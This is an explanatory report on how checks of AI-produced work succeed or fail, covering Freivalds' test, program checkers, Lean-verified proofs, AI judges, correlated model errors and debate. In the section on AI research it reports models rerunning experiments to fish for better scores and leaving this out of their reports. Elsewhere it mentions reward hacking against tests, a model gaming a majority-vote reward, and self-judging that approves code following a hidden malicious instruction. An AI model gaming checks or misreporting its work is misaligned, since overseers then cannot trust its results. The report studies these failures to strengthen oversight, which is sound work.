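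A check that an agent writes for its own work can establish correctness only if it meets three conditions. Its standard must come from outside the agent. The check must be sound, meaning that it rejects every wrong answer, or misses one only with a small, known probability, however the agent arrived at the answer. People must also be able to trust whatever runs the check, which they can't if the agent can alter it. The tests that agents write for their own code usually lack an outside standard and are not sound in this sense.

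### Freivalds' test

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers with n rows and n columns) by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result with far less work.

Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random vector r whose n entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two vectors always match. Each of the three matrix-vector products takes only n² multiplications.

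For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the program returns (4, 4) and (10, 9). There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Fail |

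The wrong answer passes half the time, and no wrong answer can do better. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some entry d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d × rⱼ + (a sum that doesn't involve rⱼ)

Whatever the other entries of r are, switching rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this total by d, so at most one of the two values makes it zero. C passes a round only if every entry of Dr is zero, so its chance of passing is at most 1/2. The chance of passing 20 rounds with fresh random vectors is at most 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

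The guarantee covers every wrong matrix, including one designed to deceive, as long as the program can't predict the vectors. An agent that knew all 20 in advance could alter a large product without any of them detecting it. The checker therefore has to choose its vectors after the agent commits to an answer. Hiding tests from a coding agent serves a similar purpose, but a hidden test suite has no proven limit on how often a wrong program passes.

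### Checkers that differ from the program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks, which Blum and Kannan (1989) presented in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. A program checker judges a program's answer to one input at a time. The definition in UC Davis' *Lecture 10* has two parts:

- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer.
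- If the program is wrong on this input, the checker rejects its answer with very high probability.

The checker may also run the program on other inputs, as Mori and Itoh explain in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. If the program is right on the input being checked but wrong on others, the definition allows the checker to either accept or reject. A rejection therefore shows that the program has a bug somewhere, but the answer being checked may still be correct.

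A checker that uses the same method as the program could repeat the program's mistakes. Collberg and Proebsting (2000), in *AλgoVista*, say that the two should use very different algorithms. To ensure this, researchers generally expect the checker's running time to grow more slowly than the program's, so that the checker doesn't have time to recompute the answer and must test it in some other way.

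A check can be independent of the work it tests if it uses a different method, even when the same author wrote both. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, yet their programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. A checker can avoid those failures by solving an easier problem. For instance, finding a factor of a large number is hard, but checking one takes a single division.

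Not every problem has such a shortcut. Collberg and Proebsting give the example of finding the cheapest tour through a set of cities, where confirming that no cheaper tour exists seems to take as much work as finding the best one. A checker can also test too little. To check a sorted list, it has to confirm that the list is in order and contains the same elements as the input. A checker that tested only the order would accept an empty list, much like the Dafny specification that Lahiri described.

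The payment service could also use a checker, a short program that searches each day's records, along with earlier ones, for two charges with the same order number. A person could read the checker in a minute, and it would find double charges from both the late-recording program and the key-checking program. If it instead looked for two charges with the same key within 24 hours, it would miss the double charges that the key-checking program makes after two days. Either version would find double charges only after they had happened.

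### Proof assistants and the Riemann hypothesis

A proof can cover every possible input at once. Proof assistants are programs that check proofs written in a formal language, and Lean is one of the most widely used. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel, a small trusted component that has to check every proof before Lean accepts it. The kernel doesn't rely on the parts of Lean that help people write proofs, so it checks a proof from an unreliable author the same way it checks one from an expert.

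In November 2026, formal verification made it possible to check a proof far too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified it as correct the next day.

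The statement is short. If ζ is the zeta function and s is a complex number, it reads

ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1 ⟹ the real part of s is 1/2

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the release's whole claim. The rest contain the proof, which people can leave Lean's kernel to check.

The standard also came from outside, since Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had vetted this statement. Volunteers put it in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. In *Verification files for the Lean proof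 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the copy of Mathlib used in the check was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that every file compiled and that both Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel accepted the proof. The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an axiom needs no proof, so an extra one could assume the conclusion. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

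Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, so Claude helped check a proof that it had helped find. This doesn't weaken the result, because the kernels verified the proof and dozens of other people compiled the same code. The verification also didn't depend on anyone understanding the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide from November 22 still lacked full proofs for 13 of the steps it relied on.

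### When the proof checker is wrong

A kernel is also a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it too, because the version used was a week old and had a different bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the problem.

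Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, questioned whether independent checkers were worth the trouble. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura described several such cases. An AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the design. The nanoda result suggests that separately designed checkers are less prone to this kind of common-mode failure.

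Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that, under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. Con-leche later accepted the Riemann proof, so Claude's work had passed a checker that Claude wrote. But the official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof, and several kernels that Claude had not written also accepted the Riemann proof.

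Some trust is still necessary. Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and a bug in the compiler could make the checker misbehave. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

An agent could also interfere with the check itself. The Lean community exported the Riemann proof as plain data so that no code hidden in the source files could affect the result. A coding agent that can edit its own tests faces no such barrier. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

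### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

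That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that weaken a statement are more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. The Riemann release has its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. One of these statements covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that some of these functions also have zeros whose real part is exactly 0, so including 0 in the range would have made the statement false and impossible to prove. Narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 0.6 would have made the statement much weaker, and every kernel would still have accepted the proof.

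In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered the paper's main result.

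The 13 percent counts only theorems that were missing altogether, so it is not an error rate for the formal statements. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the statements, although the Xena Project had no reason to expect problems.

People make similar mistakes when they describe their own results. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a small website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its claims of machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved.

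Comparing statements is harder when they depend on new definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and the Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The Xena Project considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the list leaves out no group, since a missing group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that the definitions aren't too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

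A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

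Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The written version bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written argument is wrong, only that it still needs ordinary peer review.

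They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one short statement with its formal version.

Software specifications can fail in the same ways. Suppose an agent has to prove that the payment service never charges twice, and it writes this specification: "If the service stores a key before charging the card, a retry with that key produces no second charge." The late-recording program always charges the card first, so the condition never holds and the specification is vacuously true. A proof assistant would accept the proof, even though a lost connection still leads to a double charge.

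A proof may also cover only a model of the software. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every input to the model, but engineers rely on testing to check that the production code matches it.

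The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favorable case because mathematicians agree on what it means, even though no one has proved it. A company that orders new software rarely has an agreed, precise statement of what it wants, and an agent may write the specification along with the code. A proof can then establish that the program meets the specification, but it gives no evidence that the specification matches what the company intended.

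### Planting faults to test the tests

One way to find a weak specification or test suite is to see whether it rejects programs known to be wrong. Mutation testing does this automatically. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Sion and April used seeded faults to measure tests in much the same way.

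The score measures how well the tests detect changes, but it takes the current program as the standard. Suppose someone asks for a function that squares a number, and the agent misreads the request and doubles the number instead. It writes one test, which expects 4 for the input 2. A mutation tool makes three mutants, and the agent then adds a second test, which expects 6 for the input 3:

| Program | Input 2 (test expects 4) | Input 3 (test expects 6) |
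|---|---|---|
| x × 2 (the agent's program) | 4, pass | 6, pass |
| x + 2 | 4, pass | 5, fail |
| x × 3 | 6, fail | 9, fail |
| x × x | 4, pass | 9, fail |

With the first test alone, the mutation score is 1 out of 3, which correctly indicates that the test is weak. Adding the second test raises the score to 3 out of 3. But the last mutant is the program the user wanted, so the score is perfect partly because the tests reject the correct program.

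Mutation testing is therefore good at exposing tests that check very little, like many of those Banik and colleagues counted, and tests that omit a case the program handles correctly. A low score does not necessarily mean the tests are weak, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program and no test can catch them. A high score does not show that the tests' expected outputs are correct. Nothing in the agent's program or tests shows that x × x is a correction and x × 3 is a fault, so telling them apart requires checking the original request or asking the person who made it.

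## AI systems as judges of their own and each other's work

Tests and proofs often can't settle whether a code change suits its project, whether an experiment supports its conclusion or whether a new model is safe to release. People used to judge these things by reading the work. Increasingly, a language model judges them instead, and sometimes it is the same model that did the work.

### How many bugs do review agents find?

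Code review is the easiest of these cases to measure, because the history of a project shows which changes introduced bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such changes from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, human reviewers had caught the bug before the project merged the change. In the other half, the bug came to light later. The researchers gave each change to a review agent without mentioning that it contained a bug. The agent succeeded if one of its top five findings matched the known bug:

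| Model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

The best overall rate rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent in about five months. Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that had slipped past human reviewers, at an average cost of about $3 per review. However, the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, and it doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and the results don't show how many of those that didn't match a known bug were worth a developer's time.

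Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs, compared with 50 percent for people alone. Both figures depend on the benchmark's design, in which people catch every bug in the first half and none in the second by definition. Opus 5 catches 64.2 percent of the second half, which makes the combined average 82.1 percent. The figures would be different for a project whose reviewers were more careful or less careful.

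Performance was up to 25.5 percent lower on 800 further tasks from two large private code bases. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs.

Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent, so few of the misses came from looking in the wrong place. Running code made up just 8 percent of their steps. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do. When an agent writes both the code and the description, any misunderstanding it has can mislead the reviewer in the same way.

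### Reviewing in the same conversation

A coding agent often reviews its own change before submitting it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of conversation affects this review. They had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had just produced the work.

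Models rated their own patches more leniently in the conversation that produced them than in a fresh one. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen working patch of its own above a randomly chosen faulty one was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it came in the same response as the patch. Most of the inflation was in the ratings of faulty patches. In one setting, judging in the original conversation made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

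Starting a new conversation is therefore a useful precaution that takes little effort. It doesn't remove every shared error, since in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models that wrote tests in a new conversation still missed most of the faults.

The bias was weak or absent when models rated work by people or other models. An AI monitor validated on a fixed set of saved examples may therefore look more reliable than it will be when it judges its own actions.

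### Do models favor their own work?

Many studies have found that judges prefer their own answers to those of other models, but a judge may prefer its own answer because it is better, or may choose wrongly because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated favoritism from mistakes caused by hard questions. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative, and asked the judge again.

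On a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answer 39.1 percent of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it chose the substitutes. Only about half of the earlier results that the researchers reproduced remained statistically significant after this correction. The models were mostly small or dated from 2024, so the size of the remaining bias may differ in current models.

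Some favoritism seems to be real. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own work on coding and health tasks where they followed a detailed list of criteria, and that the bias was stronger when they correctly identified the work as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges did not know who had produced the work. But judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

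Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that stating who wrote the code had little effect. Chae and colleagues used a task with no right answer, so a label may have more influence when the judge has no facts to check. Hiding the author's identity has little downside in either case.

### Consistent models that repeat mistakes

A model that agrees with itself when it checks its own work may still be unreliable. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this self-agreement in 10 models across 491 concepts. Each model produced something meant to have a specified property, then judged whether it did. For example, a model would rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then try to answer the new question. The study used 12 kinds of test and adjusted the scores for agreement by chance.

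They then examined a collection of mistakes that language models had made on medical questions and that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions.

The analysis covers 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, but the association between consistency and mistakes appears only when comparing different models. Within a given model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes on it (p = 0.66). The effective sample size is therefore closer to 10 than to 440. The ten models also aren't fully independent, since four come from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google.

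Mancoridis and Hitzig report p = 0.036 for the association, using a method suited to a large number of models. Using a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, a common correction for small numbers of groups, would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

The ten models also differ in many other ways. A model that tends to say yes will approve more of its own work, which raises its score on many of the tests, and it may also accept bad medical reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from this tendency. The correlation also became much weaker when they removed the one of the 12 tests that measures whether a model endorses a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. Incomplete advice is a common mistake in the medical collection, particularly about how urgently a patient needs care, so the correlation may partly reflect one specific habit in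 how models judge incomplete answers.

The results show that a model can be highly consistent and still make many mistakes, so consistency alone is a poor reason to trust it. But consistency may not cause the mistakes, and another ten models might not follow the same pattern.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Agreement becomes riskier when it is used as a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without telling it the answers. The model attempted each problem 32 times. The researchers treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

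This worked well at first, and accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers. On the third and hardest, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Longer training on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse.

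Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote can raise its accuracy, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model faces ten problems. On six of them, 60 percent of its attempts are right. On the other four, 30 percent are right and 70 percent give the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 48 percent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it will get the first six right every time and the other four wrong every time. Its accuracy rises to 60 percent, but it loses the right answers it sometimes gave to the four harder problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes a model toward its most likely answer in this way, whether or not that answer is correct.

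Real training can do better than the example, because what a model learns on one problem may help on another. It can also do worse, because the reward measures only agreement and a model can earn full marks by giving the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that learned to answer 0 to science questions. On a question about a sugar solution, its written reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward.

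Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. Other researchers have tried safeguards such as comparing answers to related questions or detecting when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such methods make a model less likely to entrench its own errors, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

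### A second opinion from another model

A second model can catch the first one's errors, provided it doesn't make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

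Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement on wrong answers would probably appear among people too. A judge that chooses the same wrong option will still mark it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

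In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with nine judges and 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

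Both studies found that errors become more alike as models become more accurate. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match those of the model it is judging.

Differences between models can be valuable. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger model improved more when the two models were less similar.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation ρ, a panel of k judges carries about as much information as

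n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and ρ was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6. On three datasets, the panel's accuracy was 0.2 points above that of the best single judge, 2.5 points below it and 6.5 points below it.

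*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models answering legal questions. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. In code review, Yang and colleagues found that combining three reviews from different models did no better than combining three from GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

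Replacing one vote on a panel of AI judges with an outside check can improve the panel's accuracy, but only when the panel is closely divided. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) had seven models judge proposed solutions, then replaced one model's vote with the result of a separate check. This raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points when the vote was 4 to 3, but changed nothing when at least five judges agreed, because one vote can't overturn a majority that large. Mistakes shared by five or more judges therefore survive, and finding them requires checking some of the cases on which the judges agree.

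### AI accounts of AI research

Research is harder to judge than a known bug or an exam answer because no answer key exists. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had two models try to invent a method for training language models that would match a recent one by human researchers. The models had never seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement after adjusting for its slower training, while Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

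Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean.

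Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left such runs out. In their reports, both models described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. The reports were mostly accurate, and the evidence of the problem was in the models' notes and run records, so a judge that read only the final reports would have had trouble finding it.

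In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

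The AI reviewer did not accept either paper in any round of revision, and it raised many of the authors' objections. One agent had tested six hand-designed measures for detecting unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and concluded that no working method existed. The human expert called this a "huge leap", and the AI reviewer had also objected that the failure of those six did not rule out others.

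The agents responded to this feedback by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when the research needed a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A strict reviewer offers less protection when an agent can choose which verdict to rely on.

The experiment offers some evidence that judging research is easier for models than producing it. If so, a strict AI reviewer could be useful even when the agents it reviews do poor work. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Showing the AI reviewer the original authors' papers as well would be a better test.

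Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Epoch AI's agents had a numerical score to beat, which may explain why they inflated their results. But one study covered only two research questions and the other only one method, so the difference could have other causes.

### When a model writes the safety tests

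A developer might ask an existing model to write its successor's safety tests. The model could invent situations that tempt the successor to misbehave, decide what counts as misbehavior and judge the responses. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that a model could write such tests in bulk. They produced 154 sets of questions, and human raters agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels.

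That is good evidence that the questions were sound. But raters who check a model's questions can't tell which ones it left out. Sion and April also found that an agent's tests of its own code were weak because of what they omitted.

Suppose the older model treats editing a failing test as routine maintenance. It would be less likely to write an evaluation that checks for this behavior, and it might not penalize the behavior when acting as a judge. A successor trained partly on the older model's answers could pick up the same habit, as GPT-5.5 did with goblins. The successor would then pass the evaluation even though both models had the problem.

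The same concern applies to Transluce's figure for overselling in the SWE-chat sessions, because one Claude model was mostly judging another. If the two have similar blind spots, the true rate could be higher.

A model can sometimes recognize its own misconduct, as o3 did when METR asked it about one of its plans to cheat. A model with a fault may therefore still be able to test for it if someone asks. The research on correlated errors used exam questions and similar tasks, so it doesn't show how often models share mistakes about safety.

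### Debate before a weaker judge

As models become more capable, the people or models judging their work may no longer understand it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a possible remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which answer is right. The judge doesn't need to solve the whole problem, because each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument. The proposal relies on a false claim being harder to defend than to refute.

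In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters can read. With debate, language-model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without it. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had some evidence that did not depend on the debaters' honesty.

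The advantage of debate is less clear when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics and coding, the results were mixed.

Debate also depends on at least one debater knowing what is wrong with the false answer. Two copies of the same model may share a misunderstanding, which can leave the one assigned to defend the true answer without a good argument for it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that checks for contradictions between models' answers have a similar limit, because they can't detect an error that the models share and make consistently.

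## Ways to keep checks tied to human intent

Catching errors that models share requires a check from outside the models, and for questions of intent, people must provide that check. They have little time, which they can spend before the code is written, while the agent works, or after it finishes.

### A contract approved before any code exists

Sion and April would start with a verification contract, a document that states what someone must demonstrate before the software ships. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees, which are claims that a test could disprove, and the evidence needed to support them. An agent may draft the contract, but a person has to approve it before any code exists, so the builder can't adjust the claims to fit its program.

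Their sample contract covers the payment requirement in one line. This fuller entry is an illustration in the same format:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction |
| First guarantee | Within 24 hours, requests from one customer with the same key produce one charge, even after a new login |
| Second guarantee | The first guarantee holds if the connection drops or the service restarts at any point |
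| Evidence | Thousands of generated sequences of payments, timeouts and retries, plus tests that fail on every deliberately broken version of the key-handling code |
| Open question | What should happen to a retry that arrives after 24 hours? |

The late-recording program would break the second guarantee. The key-checking program would satisfy both guarantees, but the open question would reveal its flaw to someone who can say what customers need. The contract therefore addresses the gap between intent and specification, which testing the program cannot close.

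The entry describes what the customer wants, so it would be equally long for a program of 500 lines or 50,000. A reviewer with ten requirements reads ten entries, however much code the agent writes. This works less well when requirements interact. Many of the programs in SpecBench failed where features interacted, and ten requirements form 45 pairs.

After testing, the person who decides on the release gets a report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. It also lists what the tests could not cover, such as simultaneous retries across several copies of the service. Sion and April leave out an overall score because they know of no sound way to combine such different kinds of evidence.

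There is little evidence so far that contracts work. Sion and April did not use contracts or reports in their experiment, and they say a user study is needed to establish whether the reports improve people's decisions. A contract can also fail the way code review does, if a busy person approves an agent's draft without thinking about what it omits.

### Withheld tests and counterexamples

An agent that can't see a test can't write code just to pass it. Withheld tests therefore narrow the gap between the visible tests and the specification. But the agent needs to know what went wrong to fix it, and showing it the failed test would make that test visible.

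In Sion and April's solution, the verifier returns only a counterexample: the requests that caused the failure, what the program did and which guarantee it broke. For the late-recording program, this would be a payment, a lost connection, a retry with the same key and two charges. The agent doesn't see the test code or a suggested fix. Because independent tests are sometimes wrong, the agent may reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. The verifier never repairs the program, since it would then be judging its own work.

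Each counterexample still reveals one case, and an agent could write a special rule for just that case. A verifier can guard against this by generating new sequences after each repair. Sion and April also limit the number of rounds, to three in their experiment. If a team reuses withheld tests for months, or uses scores on them to pick the best of many programs, those tests gradually become another target.

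Withheld tests also miss whatever the full suite misses. Gabor and colleagues found that withholding a random share of each problem's tests only minimally improved the detection of reward hacking. The incomplete solutions that passed every test did so because the whole suite had poor coverage. An AI judge that read the problem and the code did better. On the clearly described problems, GPT-4.1 made no known errors in judging the work of Codex and Claude Code.

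That comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking or heuristic solutions. People mainly reviewed solutions that a judge or another automated check had flagged, so they could have overlooked cases that every method missed. Gabor and colleagues still see a use for withheld tests as a first filter in large studies, since running them takes few resources. Withheld tests of a different kind from the visible ones, such as SpecBench's tests of combined features, should reveal more than tests withheld at random from the same suite.

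### Verifiers that change with the model

A fixed check becomes less reliable as models learn its weaknesses. *The Verification Horizon* argues that a good verifier for training needs three properties, and that most existing ones have only two:

| Verifier | Cheap enough for training | Faithful to intent | Hard to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Yes | Covers only a thin layer | Fairly |
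| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

This generalizes from current methods, and the entries are rough. The people who judged the robot hand in 2017 were faithful to the intent but easy to fool. Lean's kernel takes little compute to run and is very hard to fool, and for the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had already agreed on a statement that captured what they meant. The trade-off is hardest to avoid when people can't state their intent that precisely.

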